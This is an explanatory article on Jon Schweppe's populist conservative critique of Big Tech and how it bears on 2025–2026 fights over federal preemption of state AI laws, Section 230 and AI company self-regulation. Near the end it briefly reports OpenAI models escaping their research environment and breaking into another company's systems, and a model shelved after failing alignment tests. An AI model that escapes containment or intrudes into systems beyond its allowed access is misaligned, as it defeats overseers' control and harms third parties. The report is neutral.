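# Jon Schweppe's populist conservative critique of Big Tech and its application to AI

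## Who Jon Schweppe is, and the dispute over state AI laws

Jon Schweppe is a conservative policy advocate who became known for attacking the legal protections and market power of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies. He is a senior advisor at the American Principles Project (APP), a socially conservative advocacy group, and spent much of 2025 at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. He developed his critique around social media and Google. Conservatives now disagree about how much of it applies to the companies building artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2025 much of the disagreement has been about whether Congress should stop states from writing their own AI laws.

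### Career

Schweppe earned a degree in economics and finance at Augustana College and worked on several political campaigns before joining the American Principles Project (APP) in 2014, according to APP's biography of him. The financial disclosure he filed on entering government, which appears on ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe* page, lists him as APP's policy director from December 2014 to March 2025. For most of the last four of those years, he was also managing partner of a consulting firm, 924 Strategies. *The Washingtonian*, a magazine about the capital, put him on its list of influential policy people in 2022 and 2023 for his work on Big Tech. That work included a 2020 report on Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and a 2021 letter on tech money.

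FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson hired Schweppe as a senior policy advisor in March 2025. Schweppe announced the job on 9 March, three days before MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025) reported it. He had pledged to take unpaid leave from APP while in federal service, and he had returned to APP by 10 February 2026. Weingarten (2026) reported the move in *People — 'Project 2025' contributor steps away from FTC*, whose headline linked him to the conservative policy plan for a second Trump term.

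APP was founded in 2009 and is based in Virginia. It calls itself a "pro-family" organization and wants the family to have the kind of influence in Washington that an industry lobby has. Schweppe's disclosure also lists pay from a sister foundation and a political action committee, so the group works on elections as well as bills.

### Populist and free-market conservatives

Populist conservatives want to use government power against large corporations that they believe harm families, workers or conservatives. Schweppe more or less chose the label himself, since his Substack newsletter is called *Populist Solutions*. His November 2021 article in *The American Conservative*, "Time to Trust Bust Big Tech", recommended antitrust legislation as the conservative answer to corporate power. The American Principles Project (APP) takes a similar approach. "Fund the FTC", one of its op-eds from May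 2026, calls on Congress to invest more in consumer protection and antitrust enforcement. Conservative groups have more often asked Congress to restrain such agencies.

A free-market conservative worries more about what the regulator will do to the same company. On AI, this camp has mostly supported a single national rule. The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, signed Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). Two industry groups, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, also signed, and a populist would point to them first.

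The two camps share a party and, since January 2025, a president, but tensions between them appeared early. At a national conservatism conference in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller used the question period to berate Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), Miller argued that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with the national conservative movement. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* dates both the start and the end of the partnership between social conservatives and the technology industry to 2025.

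### What Schweppe has said about AI

Jon Schweppe has said very little about AI that can be easily traced. Ray's author page *Jon Schweppe* (2022) at *The American Conservative*, with updates to June 2026, lists seven articles by him since October 2020. They deal with tariffs, abortion, elections, antitrust, Section 230 and Big Tech, and none has AI in its title. The most recent, from 20 June 2026, defends Trump's tariffs. No press quotation or signed statement of his on AI has turned up either, though he may have made one, most likely on his Substack or X account.

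APP, however, has taken positions on AI under its own name. On 30 April 2026 it praised the Senate Judiciary Committee for advancing the GUARD Act, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require AI chatbots to verify users' ages, keep minors away from "AI companion" systems that simulate an emotional relationship, and penalize companies that expose children to sexual or manipulative content. In American Principles Project's *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026), the group's president, Terry Schilling, set children's safety against the "unchecked interests of Silicon Valley". Schweppe had been back at APP for at least eleven weeks by then, but the release does not mention him.

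APP's support for a federal chatbot law also leaves open whether it wants states to go further or wants Congress to set one rule for the whole country. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* doesn't answer this, because it mentions APP only as a signer of a letter asking the attorney general to investigate Apple over testimony in its court fight with Epic Games.

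### What Congress could do to a state law

Preemption means federal law displacing state law on the same subject, and it can be stronger or weaker. Suppose a state passes a law requiring companies to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 uses a companion chatbot, and the state attorney general can fine companies that don't.

Congress might respond with a moratorium, a ban for a set number of years on states making or enforcing AI laws. Under a ten-year moratorium, the chatbot law could remain law, but the attorney general could not bring cases under it until the moratorium ended. Congress would not have to replace the state law with anything.

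Congress might instead write its own chatbot rule requiring parental consent for children under 13. If that rule is a federal floor, a national minimum standard that states may exceed, the state can still require consent for 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds. If it is a federal ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, the state can no longer require consent for those ages.

| What Congress does | A 12-year-old in that state | A 15-year-old in that state |
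|---|---|---|
| Nothing | State law requires consent | State law requires consent |
| Ten-year moratorium, no federal rule | No consent rule | No consent rule |
| Federal floor at under 13 | Federal and state law require consent | State law requires consent |
| Federal ceiling at under 13 | Federal law requires consent | No consent rule |

The floor and the ceiling in this example have the same age limit and could share almost every word. What happens to the 15-year-old depends on the clause on whether states can pass stricter laws, so lobbyists on both sides read that clause first.

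In practice, Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how it has handled earlier technologies and found that it usually leaves federal and state governments with separate or overlapping authority. A bill can put a ceiling on one kind of AI law and leave another kind alone, so each proposal below raises the question of what it would have done to the chatbot law.

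### The attempts at preemption, 2025–2026

The first and bluntest attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It would have suspended the chatbot law and nearly all other state AI laws. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected in its *Statement on House Vote to Advance Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation* (2025) that this was a policy measure inside a budget bill, and that Congress had passed only one AI safety law of its own. The Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Schweppe was then in his fourth month at the FTC, and nothing links him to the campaign that defeated it.

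Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the Senate's decision as a clear rejection of the moratorium but warns of lasting pressure to centralize authority. The following months bore out the warning. By 17 November, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Matsui (2025), in *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*, objected, citing the 99–1 vote and the absence of any meaningful federal protections. Republican leaders dropped the idea, which conservative family-policy advocates had also opposed. Hours later, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI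 Policy*, those advocates learned that the White House was considering an executive order to the same end.

President Trump signed that order on 11 December 2025. It could not repeal state laws, so it targeted them indirectly. The National Education Policy Center describes a ninety-day review to identify "onerous" state laws, a Justice Department task force to sue the states that have them, and conditions on $42 billion of federal money for rural internet access. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the order also directs the FTC to issue guidance arguing that the federal ban on deceptive business practices already preempts certain state AI laws. Schweppe worked at the FTC for much of that year, but no source connects him with the guidance.

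The order publicly divided the right. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quoted a text message in which Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and leading populist voice, accused the White House AI adviser David Sacks of misleading the president and called the plan "AI Amnesty". The order's legal force is also disputed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

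If EPIC is right, preemption has to come from Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework, which changed no law. In it the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", a passage that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes. Supporters of preemption usually call these discordant laws a patchwork, meaning differing state AI laws that one company must obey at once.

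There was a narrow exception for children. Under the wording in the Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon*, states would keep their "generally applicable" child protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even where AI generated the material. A parental consent rule written specifically for chatbots is not obviously "generally applicable", so the hypothetical law might well have fallen outside the exception. Steyer responded the same day in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), saying that the federal government can set minimum standards but should not stop states from passing and enforcing AI safety laws.

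Not all populists opposed a national rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, promoted her own draft bill that spring. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she promised protection for children, creators, conservatives and communities, and she counted Mike Davis of the Article III Project among her supporters. Davis's group had signed the same Apple letter as APP. Conservatives who are hostile to Big Tech can therefore still disagree about preemption.

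In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, ArcaMax reported. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

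Much of the coverage shortened this to a three-year preemption of state AI laws, which makes it sound broader than it was. The chatbot law would probably have survived because it governs who may use a finished product, but a state law requiring safety tests before a company trains a model probably would not have. State lawmakers were nonetheless anxious about losing their powers again, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

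On 8 June, soon after the draft appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House and its allies in Congress were working on a separate package, and that the Obernolte–Trahan text was not the likely vehicle. A spokesperson denied that the new package amounted to blanket preemption. Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, though, had repealed its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" by July, when the administration singled out that ban in another proposal against state AI laws, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

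By December 2026, the leading bills in Congress had moved away from preemption. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, in its article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is the revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had proposed a three-year preemption in June. None has passed.

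## The Section 230 precedent

Opponents of preemption often warn that it would give AI companies a second Section 230. Schweppe spent years attacking Section 230, but he has not joined in that warning, and in March 2026 he came out in favor of a national AI standard that would preempt many state laws. He may have overlooked the lesson of his own work or drawn a different one, depending on what Section 230 does and what he thought was wrong with it.

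### How Section 230 works

Congress wrote Section 230 because two court rulings had left online services that moderated users' posts at greater legal risk than those that didn't. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for defamation in a newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. Four years later a New York judge ruled that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict indecent material directly, and a speaker on a podcast from FIRE, a free speech organization, describes Section 230 as the alternative to that approach.

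The main clause of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. *Sunset and Renew*, by Stanger, Lanier and Tang, opens with this wording. If a user of a neighborhood forum falsely accuses a plumber of theft, the plumber can sue the user but not the forum. Since a 1997 appeals court ruling, this has generally been true even if the forum knew about the post and left it up.

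Another clause protects the forum when it removes posts. If it deletes the plumber's angry reply in good faith because it finds the reply harassing or "otherwise objectionable", the plumber cannot win damages. Section 230 also preempts state law, with no expiry date. It bars claims under any state or local law that is inconsistent with it, so the plumber's state legislature cannot make forums liable for users' false accusations.

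Section 230 does not block federal criminal cases, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. It also does not cover content that the service itself helped to create, which matters a great deal for chatbots. People can still sue the users who post harmful content, but those users are often impossible to find. The Office of Rep. Patronis' *PROTECT Act FAQ*, written for a House bill against Section 230, points out that users can hide behind fake names, so a victim may have nobody to sue.

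### The 2020 report

Schweppe wanted to keep Section 230 but amend it. In *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids* (2020), he and civil liberties attorney Craig Parshall argued that the law "still has value" but had failed at both its purposes, because platforms were removing legitimate speech while pornography spread.

They put much of the blame on concentration. Facebook reached nearly 2.5 billion people, Google handled more than 90 percent of searches, and Amazon sold almost half of all books in the United States. They then listed decisions against conservatives and Christians. For example, a platform had refused a Catholic college's ad because it showed a crucifix, and the anti-abortion site LifeNews had lost reach after a "partly false" rating. They also said platforms of every size had little reason to keep minors away from indecent or exploitative material when nobody could sue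 them over it.

The list shows that platforms made decisions conservatives resented, some of them hard to defend. But Parshall and Schweppe did not count removals or compare them with what happened to left-wing users, so the examples cannot show how much of the problem was bias rather than clumsy moderation of everyone.

Their plan had six parts, and half of them applied only to the largest firms.

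| Proposed change | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| No immunity for taking part in illegal online conduct | All services and users |
| No immunity for knowingly permitting an adult's illicit contact with a child | All services and users |
| No immunity for distributing indecent or harmful material without effective screening of under-18s | All services and users |
| No immunity for moderation that departs from First Amendment standards | Market-dominant platforms |
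| A right for users to sue for damages over removal of protected speech | Market-dominant platforms |
| Certification by the FTC and Justice Department, which courts could consider but need not follow | Market-dominant platforms |

Even without Section 230, a user who sued Facebook for closing their account would need to show that Facebook had broken some law. They could not rely on the First Amendment, because it binds only the government.

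The two complaints conflict. Conservatives whose posts disappear want platforms to remove less, while parents who find pornography on a child's phone want them to remove more. A platform that followed First Amendment standards would have to leave up a lot of pornography, since the Constitution protects much of it for adults. Parshall and Schweppe's solution was age screening, which would give adults, but not children, access to nearly everything that is legal. Their plan doesn't work without it, which helps explain why age verification is also Schweppe's main demand on AI six years later.

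They also had a historical argument for attaching conditions. In their telling, the 1996 law was a "quid pro quo" in which platforms would clean up the internet in return for immunity. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on indecent material but left the immunity standing, so on this view the public lost the cleanup it had been promised while the industry kept its protection.

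A House bill later in 2020 closely followed the plan, according to the American Principles Project, and another came in 2021. Neither became law.

### The case for leaving Section 230 alone

Free-market conservatives think populists would hurt the wrong companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2022) argues that today's market leaders, unlike small services, might be able to absorb the legal costs of repealing Section 230. A forum with a few thousand users and no legal department can win every case and still be bankrupted by legal fees. If so, repeal would protect Facebook from competitors. Parshall and Schweppe partly avoided this problem by applying their speech conditions only to dominant firms, but a small forum would still have had to check users' ages or risk being sued.

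Repeal could also lead platforms to remove more conservative speech. A platform liable for its users' posts has good reason to delete anything that draws a complaint, and posts about abortion, gender identity or vaccines draw many. In an interview that appears in R Street Institute's *The Senate Is Considering An AI Bill*, Adam Thierer warned conservatives that removing Section 230 would "come back to haunt them" and added that Trump owed his success to platforms that let him get around the traditional media. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* (Inserra, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise treats the law as part of the solution to problems with technology.

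This is a strong objection to repeal. It has less force against the 2020 plan, which would have penalized dominant platforms for removing lawful speech, but that plan has a constitutional problem. Parshall and Schweppe described platforms as "just conduits" for other people's content, with a weaker First Amendment defense than a newspaper has. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), however, a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it chooses and arranges posts for its feed. Parshall and Schweppe would answer that Congress can attach conditions to a benefit it grants. That is often true, but Congress generally cannot make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right.

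The Competitive Enterprise Institute warns that asking politicians to define unacceptable speech invites abuse. The FTC would do the certifying, and control of the agency changes with the presidency, so a conservative who likes the idea under Andrew Ferguson might not like it under a chairman appointed by a Democrat.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute also objects to age verification as a way to protect children, because it takes away adults' privacy and anonymity. A later edition of its *Free to Prosper* recommends spending more on law enforcement instead. That would help police catch people who exploit children, but it would do little to keep a thirteen-year-old from finding legal pornography.

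### From Section 230 to AI

The argument that preemption would repeat Section 230 starts from the premise that Congress protected an industry it did not yet understand. Schweppe made a similar point in American Principles Project's *APP Releases Blueprint to Amend Sec. 230, Combat Big Tech Censorship* (2020), saying that Congress passed Section 230 when the internet was "still in its infancy" and that the law no longer functioned as it should.

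The next claim is that protection made the industry powerful. In the same release, Parshall said that a "1996 gift of lawsuit immunity" had emboldened a few companies that now dominated online information. Mike Davis of the Article III Project also blames Section 230 for helping to create tech monopolies, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. This seems the weakest part of the argument. A business like Facebook's probably needed Section 230, but the law protected MySpace just as much, so it doesn't explain why Facebook got so large. Amazon's share of book sales also owes little to immunity for users' posts.

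There is better evidence that the protection became hard to remove. Trump and Joe Biden both tried to repeal Section 230, as Blaszczyk (2024) points out in *Section 230 Reform, Liberalism, and Their Discontents*, but it is still in force. The Heritage Foundation's *A Measure That Would Force Big Tech To Protect Kids Online* proposes a fixed expiry date, on the theory that Congress will act only when it has to. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more generally in *A New Section 230* (2025) that once an industry has grown up with little accountability, the political will to fix the harms never arrives.

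Carson sees AI chatbots repeating the pattern of social media, whose companies had little incentive to design for children's well-being. Parents had described chatbots' effects on their children to a Senate subcommittee that month, and preemption would remove the state laws written in response. Carson's group and the conservative Institute for Family Studies made the same case in a letter with 28 signatories, timed to Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. They acknowledge that Section 230 "played an important role in the early internet" but warn of repeating the mistake at a much larger scale, as quoted in MacKenzie's *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called the 2025 moratorium "Section 230 on steroids" in a statement that RedState's *Republicans Split on Federal Government's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes.

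Schweppe has not joined them. He wrote about AI in his newsletter a few days after the White House released its March 2026 framework, and APP republished the article. In it he calls the argument for a moratorium "fairly sound", citing competition with China, the risk of California setting the rules, and compliance costs for "upstart companies". He writes that the trouble was that the public wanted some regulation, citing a poll in which 81 percent of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI. He welcomes the framework as a federal standard that would include age verification.

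In exchange for his support, he wants age checks on pornography sites through the SCREEN Act, age checks in app stores through the App Store Accountability Act, and some protection for children using chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he writes. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes this line. He does not mention Section 230.

His position fits the 2020 report better than it first appears to. Parshall and Schweppe complained that Congress had given immunity away "with no strings attached". Someone who believes that might well conclude that Congress should set conditions now, while the industry still wants something from it. Schweppe doesn't make this connection, so it is only a guess at his reasoning.

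But his own account of *Reno* gives him reason to worry about the deal. If Congress traded preemption for age verification, courts could strike down the age checks and leave the preemption in place, just as they left the immunity in 1997. The SCREEN Act looks fairly safe because the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites in 2025. Age checks for whole app stores are riskier because they affect far more lawful speech. Congress could solve the problem with a clause ending preemption if courts block the child protections, but Schweppe does not ask for one in his article.

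Some free-market conservatives dislike the bargain for the opposite reason. In June 2026, the White House was gauging support for a similar package and met with APP, among others. That month, *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) described the package as a plan to trade free expression online for free markets.

### Would preemption block lawsuits?

Section 230 can block more of an injured person's claims than preemption does. If Congress preempted the chatbot consent law from the earlier example, a parent whose child was harmed might still sue for negligence or for selling a defective product. Where Section 230 applies, it bars those claims as well.

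How much liability under state law survives a moratorium depends on the wording. The American Spectator's *The Big Beautiful Bill's Moratorium on AI Regulation Is Dangerous* quotes the 2025 moratorium as covering "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". The bill contained an exception meant to preserve civil liability. A critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the exception preserved nothing and that the bill would have shielded AI companies from all accountability under state law. On that reading, Cantwell's comparison was fair.

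The March 2026 framework is narrower. It recommends that laws that bind everyone, such as those against fraud, continue to apply to AI. But it would bar states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. This provision is the framework's closest parallel to Section 230. If a student uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, the state could prosecute the student but could not penalize the developer for the student's crime. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm, there may be no third party, and the provision would not obviously help the company.

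The framework also advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its child safety rules. This would limit new grounds for lawsuits but not necessarily remove existing ones. Carson's group is more critical of the whole package, which MacKenzie describes in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* as shielding AI companies from liability under state and federal law. Schweppe quoted the liability language in his article and said he would not be the one to quibble.

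General laws can be effective against tech companies. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection laws and ordered it to pay $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube for her addiction to them, according to Digital Politics' *Platform governance goes to court*. Meta and Google said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Both juries decided against companies that have Section 230, which suggests that the law protects them less than its critics acknowledge. An exception for generally applicable laws would probably preserve suits like New Mexico's against AI companies.

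The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, a conservative critique, argues that lawsuits matter after someone has been hurt, but government also has a duty to prevent harm it can foresee. General consumer law lacks some of the rules needed to do this. For example, no such law requires a chatbot company to ask a parent's permission. Other conservatives consider liability the better tool, as long as it is strict enough. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its system causes even if nobody proves carelessness.

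Section 230 may not protect AI companies from liability for what their chatbots say. The law gives a company no immunity for content it is even partly responsible for creating, and a chatbot composes its own replies rather than hosting what users write, as a forum does. During 2023 oral arguments in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might not be protected.

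The early cases did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia proceed with most of her suit against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company had relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230, and the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The parties later settled. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds in a radio host's suit over false statements by ChatGPT.

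### What would settle the comparison

The most useful test of any preemption bill is whether Garcia's suit and New Mexico's could go ahead under it. If both could, the bill lacks the legal immunity that critics most hate in Section 230, whatever it does to state regulators. If appeals courts rule that Section 230 covers chatbot output, AI companies will already have much of the immunity that Carson fears, and losing state rules as well would be more serious.

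An expiry date should make a difference too. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, while Section 230 has lasted thirty. Temporary protections can still become permanent, as happened after Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years in 1998. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Repealing a permanent preemption law would probably take another, but a temporary one would lapse unless Congress voted to renew it.

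Evidence about prevention is harder to get. Some states now have rules for chatbots and others rely on general law, so researchers could compare what happens to children in each. Schweppe would be giving up little by trading away the chatbot rules if they make no difference, but if they do prevent harm, he has probably asked for too little in return.

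## Self-regulation and concentrated corporate power

If Congress preempts state AI laws and puts little in their place, the public will depend more on self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety rules with no legal duty to do so. Schweppe's view of AI companies' safety promises is not on record, but he has said a lot about large companies in general, and little of it suggests that he would trust those promises.

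### Why populists want to check large companies

Conservatives have long argued that a government with too much power will abuse it, and populists think the same of companies. In his 2021 Townhall article *Concentrated Power Is Always and Everywhere a Dangerous Phenomenon*, Schweppe responded to Andy Smarick of the Manhattan Institute, who wanted conservatives to make a better case for decentralizing the state. Schweppe mostly agreed but worried that a state with too few powers would leave people "completely defenseless" against big business.

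Schweppe argued that a dominant company can hurt consumers without raising prices. It can buy a rival early, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp, or push its own inferior product, as he said Google did when it steered people from Yelp's reviews to Google's. It can also pressure politicians. South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, had just vetoed a bill to keep transgender athletes out of women's sports, and he suspected that she feared Amazon, which planned to bring 1,000 jobs to Sioux Falls. He based this on press reports and the suspicions of local Republicans.

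Meador developed the argument more fully in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025), written while he was an FTC commissioner and Schweppe was an adviser there. Free-market conservatives usually say that a company cannot use force, but Meador answers that it can still cut a person off from commerce, speech or a bank account. They say that nobody has to deal with a company, and he replies that a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go. They also say that a company cannot take away constitutional rights, and he replies that a right is worth little if the state lets a private company override it. He also thinks it makes no difference whether a company grew large fairly, because the danger comes from what it can do with its power.

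Free-market conservatives would probably resist that last step most. In their view, a company that won its customers by serving them well can lose them to a better competitor, and the courts can handle fraud and injury in the meantime. *Khanservatives Are Wrong About Big Tech* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes conservatives for trying to "weaponize antitrust" over the industry's "supposed sins". The nickname refers to Lina Khan, Joe Biden's FTC chair. Populists like lawsuits too, but they think existing law gives people too few grounds to sue. In *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom*, Hawley complains that antitrust cases can take decades and proposes letting parents and censored users sue tech companies directly.

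Court rulings have since supported both sides. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta, Facebook's parent company, no longer had a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The Meta ruling supports the free-market view, although Meta had owned Instagram for thirteen years by then.

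AI companies may be more prone to concentration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2026 that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running the models takes so much computing power (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He denied that only one or a few companies would survive. Anthropic itself is evidence for both claims, since a newcomer could evidently still challenge Google but also became enormous very quickly. The company was founded in 2021 and by August 2026 had revenue of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025.

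In 2021, Schweppe proposed both antitrust measures and what he called "policy reprisals". He praised Georgia for taking a tax break away from Delta Air Lines in 2018, after the company cut ties with the National Rifle Association, and noted that Delta was now staying out of the debate over the state's election bills. Six days after his article appeared, Delta's chief executive publicly called Georgia's new election law unacceptable. Even if reprisals worked better, they would be an odd way to protect free speech, because the government would be punishing a company for its politics.

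### The 2021 letter

Schweppe also believed that Big Tech was paying to keep Republicans from acting. In a letter to Republican members of Congress and their staff on 7 June 2021, he accused the companies of "pouring millions of dollars into center-right think tanks" to co-opt the party (American Principles Project, 2021). He cited a Daily Caller article that named R Street, the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), TechFreedom and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as recipients of Google's money. He pointed readers to Google's and Facebook's own lists of the groups they support.

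In the letter, he threatened that those who took the money would be "spotlighted on the national stage just as much as those who give". He urged congressional staff to find out who funded a group before agreeing to meet it, especially about Section 230, antitrust or appointments to agencies such as the FTC. In his view, meeting a group that took "notable sums" from Google was no different from meeting Google's own policy team.

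Six weeks later APP launched BigTechFunding.org, a database of think tanks, academic centers and advocacy groups that had received money from Big Tech, according to American Principles Project's *APP Launches Online Tool to Track Big Tech's Political Influence* (2021). Its browser extension labeled people on Twitter. ProMarket reproduced one label, which listed Facebook, Google and Amazon as funders of the person's organization. That September Schweppe and three others signed a letter asking Republicans to support a bipartisan package of antitrust bills, according to American Principles Project's *Conservative Leaders Urge GOP to Support Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (2021).

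The conservative site Hot Air rejected the June accusations in *American Principles Project's baseless accusations over Section 230*, which points out that Cato and R Street opposed any change to Section 230 while Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was asking Congress to change it. Both groups also opposed the minimum wage increases that Google and Facebook promoted. AEI's scholars disagreed with each other about Section 230, and one of them had criticized YouTube, which Google owns, for removing too much content.

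Hot Air is right that these groups were not taking orders. If they had been, they would have followed Zuckerberg when he changed his position. Schweppe's letter gives no sum for any group and no example of one that changed its mind after a donation. But Hot Air did not deny that the groups took the money, and a donor can gain influence without changing anyone's mind. Google can fund people who already agree with it so that they can hire more staff. That makes disclosure reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating every recipient as a Google lobbyist.

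Another weakness of the letter was its premise that tech companies censored conservatives out of bias, which was Schweppe's main reason for treating their money as worse than other corporate money. Klar (2021), in *Conservative group pressuring lawmakers with financial ties to tech giants*, noted a lack of evidence for this claim.

### Company promises in 2026

Anthropic gave populists a good reason for distrust in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It now argued that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while its competitors continued. No law had required the promise or prevented Anthropic from withdrawing it. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI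 company".

Other decisions that year suggest the opposite. In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped the closed setting it used for research and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safety controls. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. No law required the pause or set those standards.

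A California law, SB 53, makes the second case less clear-cut. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any major change within 30 days. If the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed were in OpenAI's published framework, OpenAI may have had a legal duty to follow them. But the law lets developers choose the standards in their frameworks, so OpenAI could have written weaker ones.

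On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and no law required it. The delay was probably a sacrifice for Anthropic, but its safety benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

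According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the same day that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing adequate safeguards. No law required this proposal either. A populist might find it more alarming than reassuring. Schweppe's 2021 letter called the tech industry a "cartel", and an agreement among leading competitors to restrict what they build could raise antitrust questions. If such limits are a good idea, a populist has reason to want the government to set them.

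These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that companies restrain themselves only when the law makes them. They fit better with a narrower complaint that the public has no say in when companies hold back or for how long. In February Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and in November it chose to delay, making both decisions itself.

In May, President Trump was about to sign an order that would have added a modest outside check on AI companies by letting them voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, called Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Zuckerberg. Trump postponed the signing indefinitely. Sacks reportedly feared that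 voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it mandatory.

The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked that week for mandatory testing and were worried about "unelected elites" controlling AI.

### Would regulation help the largest companies?

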